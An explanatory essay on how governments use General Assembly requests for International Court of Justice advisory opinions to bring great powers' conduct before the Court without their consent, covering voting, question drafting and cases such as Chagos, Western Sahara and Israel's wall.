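# International Court of Justice advisory opinions as a way around great-power consent

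## The Court, consent and the advisory procedure

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), in The Hague, is the main court of the United Nations. The UN Charter created it in 1945, and it began work the following year. The Court decides lawsuits between states, known as contentious cases, and answers legal questions from UN bodies in advisory opinions. It can hear a contentious case only if both states have agreed to its jurisdiction, but it can give an advisory opinion without any state's agreement. Several times in the past two decades, governments that had no way to sue a powerful state have persuaded the UN General Assembly to ask the Court about that state's conduct.

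The great powers in the UN system are the five permanent members of the Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each can veto the Council's resolutions but not the election of judges to the Court. Under the Court's Statute, the treaty that governs its work, the General Assembly and the Security Council vote separately for the fifteen judges, and a candidate needs an absolute majority in both. The permanent members' votes count the same as other Council members' in these elections. Britain, which had had a judge on the Court since its first day, lost its seat in 2018.

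### Consent in contentious cases

Only states can be parties to a contentious case. Every UN member is automatically a party to the Statute, but that does not amount to consent to be sued. Under the consent principle, no court can decide a state's disputes without its agreement. This principle follows from sovereignty. As the ICJ explains in its answers to common questions, states are free to choose how they resolve their disputes.

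Article 36 of the Statute covers the main ways of giving consent. Two states can sign a special agreement to take a dispute to the Court, as the United States and Canada did in 1981 over a maritime boundary. A state can also join a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about that treaty to the Court. More than 300 treaties have such a clause, and most of the cases involving the United States have come to the Court this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025). Occasionally a state accepts jurisdiction after another has filed a case against it.

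The last and broadest way to consent is a declaration under Article 36(2), the "optional clause". In it, a state accepts in advance the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes about the meaning of a treaty, any question of international law, any fact that would amount to a breach of an international obligation, and the reparation due for such a breach. The declaration applies only in disputes with other states that have made one. States may attach reservations, but the other state in a dispute can rely on them too, so a state that excludes fishing disputes cannot use its declaration to bring one.

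The Canadian legal scholar Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, counts 74 states with declarations, fewer than 40 per cent of the UN's 193 members, and 58 of the 74 have at least one substantive reservation. In May 1994, for example, Canada added a reservation excluding disputes over its enforcement measures against fishing vessels in part of the north-west Atlantic. Ten months later Canadian officials boarded a Spanish trawler on the high seas and forced it into port. Spain sued, and the Court held that the reservation left it without jurisdiction. The judges wrote that states make such reservations "sometimes precisely because they feel vulnerable about the legality of their position".

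### Why Britain is the only permanent member left

The United Nations' official register, *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*, lists the French and American declarations as lapsed or ended. France gave notice that it was ending its declaration in January 1974, while Australia and New Zealand were suing it over nuclear tests in the Pacific. The United States did the same in October 1985, after the Court had ruled that it could hear Nicaragua's case about American support for armed rebels. The People's Republic of China told the UN in 1972 that it did not recognise the previous Chinese government's 1946 declaration. Russia is not on the list.

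That leaves Britain, whose current declaration dates from February 2017, a few months after it defeated a suit by the Marshall Islands over nuclear disarmament. The declaration now excludes disputes connected with nuclear weapons unless the other nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the same four great powers) have also consented and joined the case. It also excludes disputes with any present or former member of the Commonwealth, so Mauritius, a member that claims the Chagos Islands from Britain, could not use the declaration to sue.

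Two further terms may make the declaration meaningless in practice. A state must give Britain six months' written notice before it files a claim, and Britain may amend or withdraw its acceptance with immediate effect. The government therefore has six months to read the claim and remove the Court's jurisdiction over it. Penny, whose main subject is a similar Canadian declaration of 2023, concludes that the British one "likely has no meaningful compulsory effect". British officials still cite it as a mark of good standing. In *The United Kingdom remains a steadfast supporter*, a speech to the General Assembly, the government's legal adviser, Langrish, offered the acceptance as proof of support for the Court.

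Even so, Webb, who was counsel for Britain in the Chagos proceeding, points out in *The United Kingdom and the Chagos Archipelago Advisory Opinion* that Britain, the United States and France are the Court's three most regular litigants. But they appear mostly in disputes that they at some point agreed to let the Court hear.

### Who may ask for an opinion, and about what

The authority for advisory opinions comes from Article 96 of the Charter, which lets the General Assembly and the Security Council ask the Court about "any legal question". The Assembly can authorise other bodies to ask about matters within their own work, and 15 specialised agencies and a handful of others currently have that permission. States cannot request opinions themselves, so a government with a grievance has to persuade one of these bodies to ask. If the grievance is against a great power, that body is nearly always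 the Assembly.

The matching provision for the Court, Article 65 of its Statute, requires a request to contain "an exact statement of the question" and provides that the Court "may" answer it. The judges read "may" as giving them discretion to decline for compelling reasons, a doctrine called judicial propriety.

A legal question is one that the Court can answer by applying international law. In 2017 the General Assembly asked the Court whether the decolonisation of Mauritius had been lawfully completed, which is a legal question, unlike whether Britain ought to give up the Chagos Islands as a matter of decency or strategy. Everyone involved knew that the answer would be highly contentious politically, but that does not affect jurisdiction. The Swiss government's guide to the procedure states the accepted position that political implications do not stop a question from being a legal one.

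### How a proceeding runs

On 19 December 2024, for example, the General Assembly adopted a resolution asking what obligations Israel has, as an occupying power and a UN member, towards the UN and other organisations working in the occupied Palestinian territory. The Court received the request from the Secretary-General four days after the vote. The ICJ's *The General Assembly of the United Nations requests an advisory opinion* (2024) sets out the standard procedure that follows. The Registrar, who heads the Court's administration, notifies every state that has access to the Court. The Court then issues an order inviting written statements from states and international organisations likely to have useful information.

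The written stage is formal and old-fashioned. An authorised official must sign each statement by hand, and someone must deliver the original to the Registry in person, by appointment, according to the ICJ's procedural note (2023). In some proceedings, participants can then comment in writing on one another's statements. Public hearings follow, at which every state and organisation that the Court invited to submit a statement may speak, even if it did not submit one.

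The judges then deliberate in private, as they do for a judgment, and decide by majority, with the President casting the deciding vote if they split evenly. They deliver the opinion at a public sitting. A judge who disagrees can publish an individual opinion under Article 57. By convention, it is called a dissenting opinion if the judge voted against the result and a separate opinion if the judge accepted the result for different reasons. These individual opinions have no legal force, but a government that dislikes the Court's opinion will usually look to them first for arguments.

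The Assembly asked for "the utmost urgency" in its 2024 request, and the Court delivered its opinion ten months later, on 22 October 2025. The climate proceeding took more than two years, from April 2023 to July 2025, and drew a record 91 written statements.

An advisory proceeding has no parties, even when the question names a single state. According to a guide to the 2008–2010 Kosovo proceeding, hosted by the Israel Democracy Institute, taking part does not bind a state to the opinion. Staying away does not stop the proceeding either. A state whose conduct is under discussion can argue that the Court should decline to answer, argue the merits, or do both, as Britain did over Chagos. But it cannot defeat the Court's jurisdiction by objecting that it never consented, an objection that ends many contentious cases at the start.

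Because advisory proceedings have no parties, they are a poor way to settle contested facts. Article 66 of the Statute refers to states that can "furnish information", and the judges have shown little wish to hear individual witnesses. The procedure suits questions that are mainly about law much better than questions about who did what.

### What "not binding" means

Under Article 59 of the Statute, a judgment in a contentious case binds only the parties and only in that case. Under Article 94 of the Charter, each UN member undertakes to comply with the Court's decision in any case to which it is a party. Members make no such undertaking for advisory opinions. The Court leaves the body that requested the opinion to decide whether and how to give effect to it.

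A state that ignores an advisory opinion may still be violating the law, because its duties do not come from the opinion. Israel's duties as an occupying power come from the Geneva Conventions and customary law, and its duties as a UN member come from the Charter. They bound Israel before anyone asked the Court about them. An opinion does not change those duties, but if the Court correctly finds a breach, the breach existed before the opinion.

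A judgment settles the legal question for the losing state, which must comply even if it sincerely believes that the judges misread the law, whereas after an advisory opinion a state is still free to say that they did. Britain did this in 1971, when the Court advised that South Africa's presence in Namibia was illegal. Anthony Kershaw, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that the opinion was not binding, though "of course entitled to the very closest consideration and respect", and that the government had considered it and rejected it. He gave a legal reason rather than relying on the opinion's advisory status, saying that South Africa's mandate over the territory had never been validly terminated and that Britain therefore could not accept the consequences the Court had drawn.

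An advisory opinion is not binding, but it has what lawyers call "authority". Fifteen judges from fifteen countries have stated what the law is after hearing those who chose to argue. Many governments treat the opinion as the best available statement of the law, and national courts and other international tribunals may rely on it. A state that rejects the opinion has to explain why its reading of the law is better than the Court's. How heavy that burden is depends on the state and on who is pressing it.

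A binding judgment is also somewhat weaker against a great power than it sounds, because the Court cannot enforce it. If a state defies a judgment, the winning state can ask the Security Council to enforce it, but a permanent member can veto the resolution, as the United States did in 1986 after losing to Nicaragua.

### The Council and the Assembly

Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a resolution on a matter of substance. The Council can also request advisory opinions, but a great power is unlikely to let through a question about its own conduct or an ally's. No state has a veto in the General Assembly. In May 2026 the United States and Russia voted against an Assembly resolution backing the Court's climate opinion, but it passed by 141 votes to eight (allAfrica, 2026).

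The Assembly has used this freedom when the Council was deadlocked. United Nations University's *Referral of questions of international law to the ICJ* describes the 2008 request on Kosovo's declaration of independence as a response to such a deadlock. The Assembly can get an answer from the Court without any great power's permission, but for the most part it can only recommend action, while the Council can impose sanctions that every member must apply.

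### Four opinions

Four opinions best show how far those tools reach. In July 2004 the Court advised that the wall Israel was building inside occupied Palestinian territory was contrary to international law, and that Israel had to stop building it and dismantle what it had built there. In February 2019 it advised that the decolonisation of Mauritius had not been lawfully completed when Britain kept the Chagos Islands, and that Britain had to end its administration of them as rapidly as possible. In July 2024 it advised that Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful and had to end as rapidly as possible. In July 2025 it advised that all states have legal duties to protect the climate system and may be responsible for failing to meet them.

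Only the Chagos opinion was directed at a great power by name. Israel is not a great power, but it ended its optional-clause declaration in November 1985, weeks after the United States did, and American vetoes have long shielded it in the Security Council. The climate question covered all states, including the five great powers. The Assembly could use the same procedure for conduct that has mostly not happened yet, such as a preventive strike (force used to stop a danger that is not yet imminent) on a rival's AI programme.

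In all four proceedings the Court answered without needing the consent of the states whose conduct was at issue. Those states then had to decide how to respond. This leaves open whether the result still depends on a great power's consent when the proceeding does not.

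## Writing the question and winning the General Assembly vote

The great powers cannot veto a request in the General Assembly, but they have votes, allies and money, and they can press other governments to help them defeat it, though this does not always work. On 15 December 1994, Britain, France, Russia and the United States voted against asking the Court about the legality of nuclear weapons, and China did not vote. The request still passed by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions, according to the voting record of the UN General Assembly's *Request for an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice* (1994).

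### Getting onto the agenda

The Assembly votes on drafts that belong to an item on its agenda, so the sponsors of a request need either a new item or an existing one that fits. Mauritius asked for a new one on 14 July 2016. Its ambassador to the UN, Koonjul, attached an eight-paragraph memorandum explaining why the Assembly needed the Court's advice on the Chagos Islands (*Request for the inclusion of an item in the provisional agenda*, 2016). The General Committee, which organises the Assembly's business, recommended taking the item on the understanding that nobody would debate it before June 2017, and the Assembly agreed on 16 September (International Court of Justice, *Introductory Note*, 2017).

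The delay left nine months for talks with Britain. *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Seeking International Court's Advisory Opinion*, the United Nations press release on the vote, gives Britain's account of them. Over three rounds, Britain offered joint management of every island except Diego Garcia, where it and the United States operate a military base. Mauritius wanted a date for the transfer of sovereignty, but Britain would say only that the transfer would happen once it no longer needed the islands for defence. A request can therefore give a state leverage before anyone votes on it, though this one did not get Mauritius what it wanted. On 15 June 2017 the Republic of the Congo submitted a draft on behalf of the African states, and the Assembly voted a week later.

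Using an existing agenda item is quicker. In 2022 the sponsors of the request on Israel's occupation included it in a nine-page resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Israeli practices affecting the human rights of the Palestinian people* (2022), considered under an item on that subject. In 2024 the sponsors of the request on Israel's duties towards UN agencies used the item "Strengthening of the United Nations system". Their revised draft, reproduced in the International Court of Justice's *Material relating to the request by the General Assembly*, is dated 12 December, and the Assembly adopted it on 19 December.

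In 2003 the Arab states used an emergency special session. The 1950 "Uniting for Peace" procedure allows the Assembly to meet at short notice when a veto has stopped the Security Council from dealing with a threat to peace. The Assembly opened its tenth such session in April 1997, over a new Israeli settlement south of East Jerusalem. It then adjourned the session "temporarily" instead of closing it, and the Assembly's President can reconvene it whenever members ask. According to the UN General Assembly's *Emergency Special Session, 23rd meeting* (2003), Kuwait asked on 1 December for the session to resume. A week later the Assembly voted to ask the Court about Israel's wall.

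Israel's ambassador, Dan Gillerman, told the General Assembly's emergency special session that the meeting was improper. He argued that Uniting for Peace applies only when the Security Council has failed in its responsibilities, and that nobody had raised the idea of an advisory opinion in the Council. The Court rejected the objection in its 2004 opinion, finding that the Council had failed when the United States vetoed a draft resolution on Israel's West Bank wall in October 2003.

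Requesting an opinion costs the sponsors little. In 2017 the UN Secretariat estimated that an opinion on the Chagos Islands would cost the organisation $450,000 to $600,000.

### Counting the votes

Under Article 18 of the Charter, decisions on "important questions" need two thirds of the members present and voting, and decisions on other questions need a simple majority of them. Members who abstain do not count as voting, so the share of votes cast in the table below is the votes in favour as a percentage of the votes for and against.

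| Request | Date of request | For–against–abstaining | Share of votes cast | Date of opinion | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 15 December 1994 | 78–43–38 | 64% | 8 July 1996 | 19 |
| Israel's wall | 8 December 2003 | 90–8–74 | 92% | 9 July 2004 | 7 |
| Chagos Islands | 22 June 2017 | 94–15–65 | 86% | 25 February 2019 | 20 |
| Israel's occupation | 30 December 2022 | 87–26–53 | 77% | 19 July 2024 | 19 |
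| Climate change | 29 March 2023 | Consensus, no vote | – | 23 July 2025 | 28 |
| Israel's duties towards UN agencies | 19 December 2024 | 137–12–22 | 92% | 22 October 2025 | 10 |

The requests for the two fastest opinions were marked urgent, but so was the request for the nuclear weapons opinion, which took 19 months. A sponsor should probably plan for a year and a half.

The Chagos vote shows how much the rule on abstentions helps sponsors. The UN General Assembly's *Request for an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2017) won 94 of the 109 votes cast (86 per cent), but only 49 per cent of the UN's 193 members voted for it. Sixty-five members abstained and 19 did not vote. If Britain had persuaded all 65 abstainers to vote no, it would still have lost by 94 to 80.

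The requests on the wall (90 to 82) and the occupation (87 to 79) would also have passed if every abstaining state had voted no. Only the nuclear weapons request would have failed, by 78 to 81. A government that abstains to avoid offending a great power therefore gives that power very little help.

Abstentions matter more after the vote, when the two sides argue about what it meant. After the vote on the wall, Israel's representative pointed out that more than half the membership had not supported the request and called the result a moral victory. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Text Requesting International Court of Justice* reports both the speech and the count of 90 votes in favour, which was 47 per cent of the 191 members at the time.

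### Does a request need two thirds?

If the request for the Chagos opinion had needed a two-thirds majority, Britain could have blocked it by persuading 33 of the 65 abstainers to vote no.

The Charter's list of important questions includes recommendations on international peace and security, and a question for the Court about a war or an occupation can look like such a recommendation. According to a UN legal opinion printed with the General Assembly's rules of procedure, the Charter sets the voting majorities and the Assembly has no power to change them.

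The 1994 request for an opinion on nuclear weapons is the best evidence that a simple majority is enough, even on a subject closely tied to peace and security. The request received 78 of the 121 votes cast, three short of two thirds. The Assembly still treated it as adopted, and the Court agreed by thirteen votes to one to answer it, according to the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*.

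But the Court did not rule on which majority the request had needed. It said that it would ignore the distribution of votes when deciding whether it had compelling reasons to decline, which is a different issue. The Assembly also set a precedent for requiring two thirds in 1946, when it upheld its President's ruling that a South African proposal to ask for an opinion needed that majority. The proposal then failed to win even a simple majority, so the ruling did not change the result.

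Practice since then favours the simple majority, and the argument for it is sound, because asking the Court a question is different from recommending action. But 1994 is the only vote in the table that tests this, since all the other recorded votes comfortably cleared two thirds. A sponsor who expects a hostile great power to raise every available objection would be wise to clear two thirds too.

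### Matters already before the Security Council

Article 12 of the Charter looks like a more serious obstacle. While the Council is exercising its functions over a dispute or situation, the Assembly may not make a recommendation about it unless the Council asks. A strict reading would let the great powers easily block a request by keeping the subject on the Council's agenda, vetoing any action on it, and then telling the Assembly to stay out.

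In its opinion on the wall, the Court held that a request for an advisory opinion is not in itself a recommendation, so Article 12 does not apply to it. The Court also noted that the Assembly and the Council had increasingly dealt with the same matters in parallel. The Council concentrated on peace and security, while the Assembly often took a broader view that included humanitarian and economic questions. The Court accepted this practice as consistent with the Charter. This matters after an opinion is issued, because a follow-up resolution, in which the Assembly endorses the opinion and asks states to act on it, usually does contain recommendations.

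### How Mauritius and Vanuatu built their majorities

The Organization of African Unity, which became the African Union, had backed Mauritius in resolutions on the Chagos Islands since 1980, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, had done so since 1983. United Nations University's *Request for an Advisory Opinion on the Legal Consequences of the Separation* (2024) attributes the timing of the request partly to African leaders' determination to finish the decolonisation of Mauritius. Mauritius had the Congo introduce the draft for the whole African Group, which made it harder for Britain to present the matter as a dispute between two countries.

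The speeches suggest that this worked. Egypt's delegate cited the common African position, and Kenya's spoke of solidarity with "a sister African nation". India shared the security concerns about the Indian Ocean but voted yes to support the principle of decolonisation. Mauritius sent Anerood Jugnauth, a former prime minister and the last surviving participant in the 1965 conference on its independence. He brought Chagossians whom the British had evicted.

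Countries did not always vote with their bloc. Chile dissociated itself from the Non-Aligned Movement's statement and abstained, and so did Indonesia and Myanmar, which wanted Britain and Mauritius to keep talking. Britain got far less support from its own bloc, the European Union, which it was then negotiating to leave. Only four of the other 27 members voted with Britain. Another 22 abstained and Cyprus voted for Mauritius, according to a news report reposted by Human Rights Voices.

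Vanuatu did not have decades of resolutions to draw on. Its campaign began with law students in a classroom there more than two years before the vote, according to Climate Action Network's *Major climate diplomacy breakthrough as United Nations asks International Court of Justice* (2023). The students called themselves Pacific Island Students Fighting Climate Change. They lobbied their own governments and then governments outside the region, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026).

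Vanuatu's government took up the idea and gathered a "core group" of 17 countries from several regions, according to UN News' *General Assembly votes to seek World Court's opinion* (2023). The group argued over the draft at length before showing it to the rest of the UN in November 2022, and several rounds of consultations followed. The International Environment Forum's *UNGA requests ICJ advisory opinion on climate change* (2023) reports that more than 120 countries had backed the text before Vanuatu formally tabled it. JURIST's *UN seeks International Court of Justice opinion on climate obligations* (2023) puts the final number of co-sponsors at 132.

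That is more than two thirds of the membership, so opponents who called a vote would have lost it publicly. The Assembly adopted the request by consensus, which means only that no state insisted on a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Requesting International Court of Justice Provide Advisory Opinion* shows that some states had reservations. The American delegate said that diplomacy would work better than a judicial process, especially for such a broad question. Iran complained that the core group had rejected its proposal to ask about circumstances that excuse states from acting. Both countries were among the eight that voted against the follow-up resolution in 2026.

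The two campaigns suggest different strategies. A state with a bloc behind it can accept a divided vote, because the request needs only a majority to pass. A state without a bloc has to negotiate its text with many more governments, which takes longer and gives them a say in the wording.

### How support shifts when the target fights back

The requests about Israel show how much harder it is to win votes for a court proceeding than for a condemnation. On 21 October 2003 the Assembly voted by 144 to four for a resolution, presented by the European Union, that called Israel's wall contrary to international law and demanded that Israel stop building it and take it down. Seven weeks later the request for an opinion on the wall got 90 votes, so at least 54 governments that had supported the demand did not vote to ask the Court. Italy, speaking for the European Union, said that a request would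 not help the two sides restart political talks. The Palestinian observer said that countries had come under "immense pressures" not to vote for it.

Israel also campaigned against the 2022 request. Yair Lapid, its prime minister for the second half of that year, contacted more than 50 world leaders to build opposition, according to *U.N. asks world court to weigh in on Israeli ‘occupation’ and ‘annexation’* (Tress, 2022). Votes against rose from eight in 2003 to 26, while votes in favour barely changed.

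Two years later the UN General Assembly's *Request for an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2024) won 137 votes, again on a question that named Israel. Its sponsors included Ireland, Norway, Slovenia and Spain, while none of the 27 sponsors of the 2003 request was European. The war in Gaza and Israel's restrictions on UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, had changed the situation greatly. But the question was also easier to support, because a government could vote to ask about aid and the UN's work without taking a position on who should own which territory.

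### Choosing the words

Sponsors have to write a question that enough governments will support and that will also produce a useful answer. This was difficult for Mauritius because its complaint was essentially about sovereignty over islands, which Britain had not agreed to let any court decide. Mauritius had already tried arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but in 2015 three of the five arbitrators held that they lacked jurisdiction over the separation of the islands. The other two found that Britain had shown "a complete disregard for the territorial integrity of Mauritius" in 1965.

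Koonjul's memorandum presented the same events as unfinished decolonisation. He argued that the Assembly had "a direct institutional interest" because it had supervised decolonisation since the UN's early years. In 1965 it had asked Britain not to break up the territory of Mauritius. The Assembly therefore put two questions to the Court, neither of which used the word "sovereignty". It asked whether "the process of decolonization of Mauritius" had been "lawfully completed" at independence in 1968, and what legal consequences followed from Britain's continued administration of the islands.

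The drafters also directed the Court to specific sources of law. Both questions refer to "obligations reflected in" four Assembly resolutions from the 1960s, all of which helped Mauritius's case. Britain and the United States objected that the request still brought a bilateral dispute before the Court without Britain's consent, and the Court had to address that objection before it could answer the questions.

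The Arab states took a different approach in 2003. Their question, in the text adopted by the UN General Assembly (2003), was about "the legal consequences arising from the construction of the wall", not whether the wall was legal. It also called Israel "the occupying Power" and the land "the Occupied Palestinian Territory", which left little doubt about the sponsors' view of the law. The Assembly had already said in October that the wall was unlawful, so in its view only the consequences were left to settle.

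The Palestinian observer, Nasser Al-Kidwa, told the Assembly that he wanted to establish both "the illegality of the wall" and the need for other states and the UN not to recognise it. A yes-or-no question about legality would have concerned only Israel, so the Court was asked about legal consequences, which allowed it to address what other states and the UN must do. That includes whether they have a duty of non-recognition, which means not treating a seriously unlawful situation as lawful or helping to maintain it. If a state is likely to ignore the Court, the duties of its trading partners and arms suppliers may be the more useful part of the answer.

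The 2022 question assumed even more. According to Security Council Report's *A/RES/77/247*, it asked about the consequences of "the ongoing violation by Israel" of the Palestinians' right to self-determination. Wording like this draws the complaint that the Assembly has already decided the legal question and wants the Court to endorse its answer, but the judges do not have to accept the assumption. In the wall proceeding, they said they could not state any consequences without first deciding whether the wall broke international law, and they decided that for themselves.

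The 2024 request also built on the Court's earlier opinions, whose findings drafters can treat as settled when they write a new question. In the text published by the United Nations (2024), the Assembly asked the Court to answer in the light of its opinions of 2004 and July 2024. The Assembly also restated one of the findings it wanted the judges to start from, that Israel is not entitled to sovereignty over any part of the territory.

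Vanuatu and its partners asked about the obligations of all states to protect the climate system, and about the legal consequences for those that had caused it "significant harm" by what they did or failed to do. They named no state. The representative of the European Union, whose members include several large historical emitters, remarked that the resolution did not prejudge whether anyone had broken the law. This made the resolution easier to support. The drawback is that a general question usually gets a general answer, and any large emitter can say that the Court was referring to other states.

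### When the Court changes the question

The Court can interpret or reformulate the Assembly's question if the wording is unclear or misses the real legal issue. The judges treat this as part of their ordinary judicial work. In the Chagos proceeding, they considered reformulating the questions and saw no need.

The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* records that in 1994 the Assembly asked whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was "in any circumstance permitted under international law". The wording was strange because international law mostly consists of prohibitions, and some nuclear-armed states argued that a state needs no permission for something that no rule forbids. The Court refused to let its answer depend on the word "permitted". It said the "real objective" was clearly to determine whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons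 was legal or illegal, and it answered that question.

Judge Oda, who cast the one vote against answering, thought the Court had been too generous. The Assembly had declared many times that using nuclear weapons violated the Charter. In an individual opinion issued with that of the International Court of Justice (1996), Oda called the drafting "extremely singular" and wrote that no UN body had ever before asked the Court simply to endorse what that body already believed. His colleagues were willing to find a proper legal question in a badly written one. That willingness can help sponsors whose drafting is flawed, but it also lets the Court decide what their question means.

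### Two requests that went wrong

Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in February 2008. That October, Serbia persuaded the General Assembly to ask the Court whether the declaration was "in accordance with international law". The vote was 77 to six, with 74 abstentions. The Court replied in July 2010 that the declaration had not violated international law.

The judges called the question "narrow and specific" and answered it narrowly. Serbia had not asked whether Kosovo was now a state, whether other countries had acted lawfully in recognising it, or whether its people had a right to secede. The Court pointed out that the Assembly had asked about legal consequences on other occasions when it wanted to know about them. International law has no general rule against declaring independence, so Serbia was likely to lose on a question about the declaration alone.

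The Court also rejected an assumption in Serbia's question, which attributed the declaration to Kosovo's Provisional Institutions of Self-Government. Those institutions operated under UN administration and had only the powers the UN had given them, so they would arguably have exceeded their powers by declaring independence. The Court concluded from the circumstances that the signatories had acted outside that system, as representatives of Kosovo's population, so the system's limits did not apply to them. Serbia had wanted a finding against Kosovo's independence, but Kosovo's supporters have quoted the opinion ever since.

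The World Health Organization (WHO) made a different mistake by asking a question it was not entitled to ask. In May 1993 its assembly asked the Court whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, "in view of the health and environmental effects". The Federation of American Scientists' *ICJ Legality of Nuclear Weapons* gives the text. As a specialised agency, the WHO may ask only about matters within its own work, and the Court held in July 1996, by eleven votes to three, that this was not one of them. The WHO can deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons whether or not their use is legal, so their legality was outside its field even though the question mentioned health.

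By then the General Assembly, which has no such limit, had also asked about nuclear weapons. The Court refused the WHO's request and answered the Assembly's on the same day.

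## Meeting the objection that the opinion evades consent

After the Assembly votes, the state whose conduct is at issue can still ask the judges not to answer. Arguing that the Court lacks jurisdiction rarely works. Webb notes that only Australia tried this in the Chagos proceeding, arguing that the questions were ostensibly about decolonisation but really about sovereignty. The judges treated this argument as a matter of interpretation.

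The usual plea is that answering would be improper for a court, and the version that great powers and their allies raise most often is about consent. It has four steps:

1. No state has to let a court settle its disputes without its agreement.
2. The question before the Court is in substance a dispute between two states, one of which has not agreed.
3. An answer would in effect settle that dispute.
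4. The Court therefore has a compelling reason to decline.

The Court accepts the consent principle, and since 1975 it has accepted that it should decline to give an opinion that would evade that principle. The argument is over whether the question put to the Court is a dispute between two states, and whether non-binding advice can settle one.

### When the Court may decline

*Legal Consequences of the Separation of the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius* (2019) explains that the ICJ has discretion to decline a request so that it can protect the integrity of its judicial function. But each answer is also the Court's contribution to the work of the United Nations, which in principle it should not withhold. The Court therefore presumes that it should answer unless there are "compelling reasons" to decline. The present Court has never found such reasons. When it turned away a request from the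 World Health Organization, it did so because it lacked jurisdiction.

*Can the International Court of Justice Decide on the Chagos Islands*, a DIPublico blog post written the week after the 2017 vote, argues that consent binds the judges as firmly in advisory proceedings as in contentious cases, even though it enters only through the Court's discretion to decline a request. The Court has said that evading the consent principle would be incompatible with its judicial character, and no court may choose to act against that character. On this argument, the judges have to decide only whether a particular answer would evade consent.

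### From Eastern Carelia to the occupation

The objection has succeeded once, before the present Court existed. When Soviet Russia made peace with Finland in 1920, it issued a declaration about self-government for Eastern Carelia, a region on the Russian side of the border. Finland said the declaration bound Russia, while Russia said the region was an internal matter. The League of Nations put the question to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, and Russia, which was not a member of the League, refused to take part. In July 1923 the judges accepted the whole argument and declined to answer, because answering would amount to deciding the dispute.

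The ICJ has never overruled that decision, but it has narrowed it almost to nothing, beginning in 1950. Britain and the United States had accused Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania of violating the human rights guarantees in their peace treaties, and the three governments refused to appoint members to the treaties' dispute-settlement commissions. The General Assembly asked the Court whether they were obliged to. None of the three was a UN member and all of them objected, so their position was much like Russia's in 1923.

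The judges answered anyway. In a passage the Court repeated in *Western Sahara* (1975), they said that the objectors had confused the rules for contentious cases with those for advisory opinions. An opinion is not binding, and the Court gives it to the UN body that requested it, not to the states concerned, so no state can prevent it. The judges also pointed out that the questions concerned only the machinery for settling the disputes and left open who was right about human rights. They rejected the claim that an answer would settle anything. Two great powers supported the advisory procedure that year.

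South Africa raised the objection in 1971, after the Security Council had asked about the consequences of South Africa's staying in Namibia once the UN had ended its mandate there. South Africa said the request concerned a live dispute between itself and other states. This time the judges denied that they were dealing with a dispute between states. They said that the Council wanted advice on the effects of its own decision, and that states disagree about the law in practically every advisory proceeding. Unlike Russia in 1923, South Africa also belonged to the organisation requesting the opinion.

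The test the Court still uses comes from its 1975 Western Sahara opinion, whose facts were much closer to those of Chagos. Western Sahara was then a Spanish colony that Morocco claimed. In September 1974 King Hassan II proposed that Morocco and Spain jointly ask the Court whether the territory had belonged to nobody when Spain colonised it. Spain did not reply. Three months later the Assembly asked the Court for an advisory opinion on much the same question. Spain complained that Morocco was using the advisory procedure to replace the lawsuit Spain had refused, and warned that this could lead to "compulsory jurisdiction being achieved by majority vote in a political organ".

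In the 1975 Western Sahara opinion, the judges retreated from the sweeping language of 1950. They said that consent does not affect whether the Court has jurisdiction, but does affect whether the Court should use it. An answer would be improper if it had "the effect of circumventing" the consent principle. They found that this one would not, because the controversy had arisen during the General Assembly's work on decolonisation and not independently between Morocco and Spain. The questions also concerned Morocco's rights at the time of colonisation, so the answer would not affect Spain's rights as the power administering the territory in 1975.

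The judges also said that Spain, by joining the UN and accepting the Charter and the Statute, had "in general given its consent" to advisory jurisdiction. On this argument, consent matters, but Spain had already given it.

The Court voted 13 to three to answer, according to the ICJ's summary. Its October opinion did not deny that a controversy existed, but said that it had arisen at the UN in New York. That was hard to reconcile with an order the Court had made five months earlier, when Morocco asked to appoint a judge ad hoc, a temporary judge whom a state may choose when it has a dispute before the Court and no judge of its own nationality there. *Separate Opinion of Judge Petrén* quotes the order, in which the Court agreed to the request because "there appeared to be a legal dispute between Morocco and Spain", to which the questions might be connected.

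In 2004 Israel and Britain argued that the question about the wall was really a dispute between Israel and the Palestinians, according to a post on the International Law Blog. The judges accepted that the two sides held opposite views. But they found that the wall directly concerned the UN because of its responsibility for peace and security, and that the question belonged to "a much broader frame of reference than a bilateral dispute". The court used the same reasoning in 2024 when it considered Israel's occupation. Both times it voted 14 to one to answer.

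### Britain's case over the Chagos Islands

Chagos was the hardest test of the "broader frame of reference" argument, because Mauritius had tried for years to bring this same dispute before a court. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Donoghue* (Donoghue, 2019) recounts the history. In 2001 Mauritius proposed taking the question of sovereignty to the ICJ, and Britain refused. Britain's optional-clause declaration at the time excluded disputes with members of the Commonwealth, so in 2004 Mauritius said it would leave the Commonwealth in order to sue. Britain then amended the declaration to exclude former members as well.

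In 2011 Mauritius tried to use the treaty against racial discrimination, which lets its parties go to the Court if negotiations fail. Britain answered that the two states had no dispute under that treaty to negotiate. The law of the sea arbitration then ended in 2015 without a ruling on sovereignty.

Britain's lawyers based their objection on this record. The United Kingdom's *Written Statement* (2018) called sovereignty "the central issue behind the Request" and argued that Mauritius had presented the issue as decolonisation only after failing to get the answer it wanted elsewhere. The statement quoted Congo, which had told the Assembly that the request would help Mauritius "to exercise its full sovereignty" over the islands. It also quoted other governments' doubts. Australia, which voted no, had said that the advisory procedure was not a proper way to determine the rights of particular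 states in a specific situation. Canada, which abstained, had said that sending a contentious case to the Court through the Assembly gets around the need for both sides' consent.

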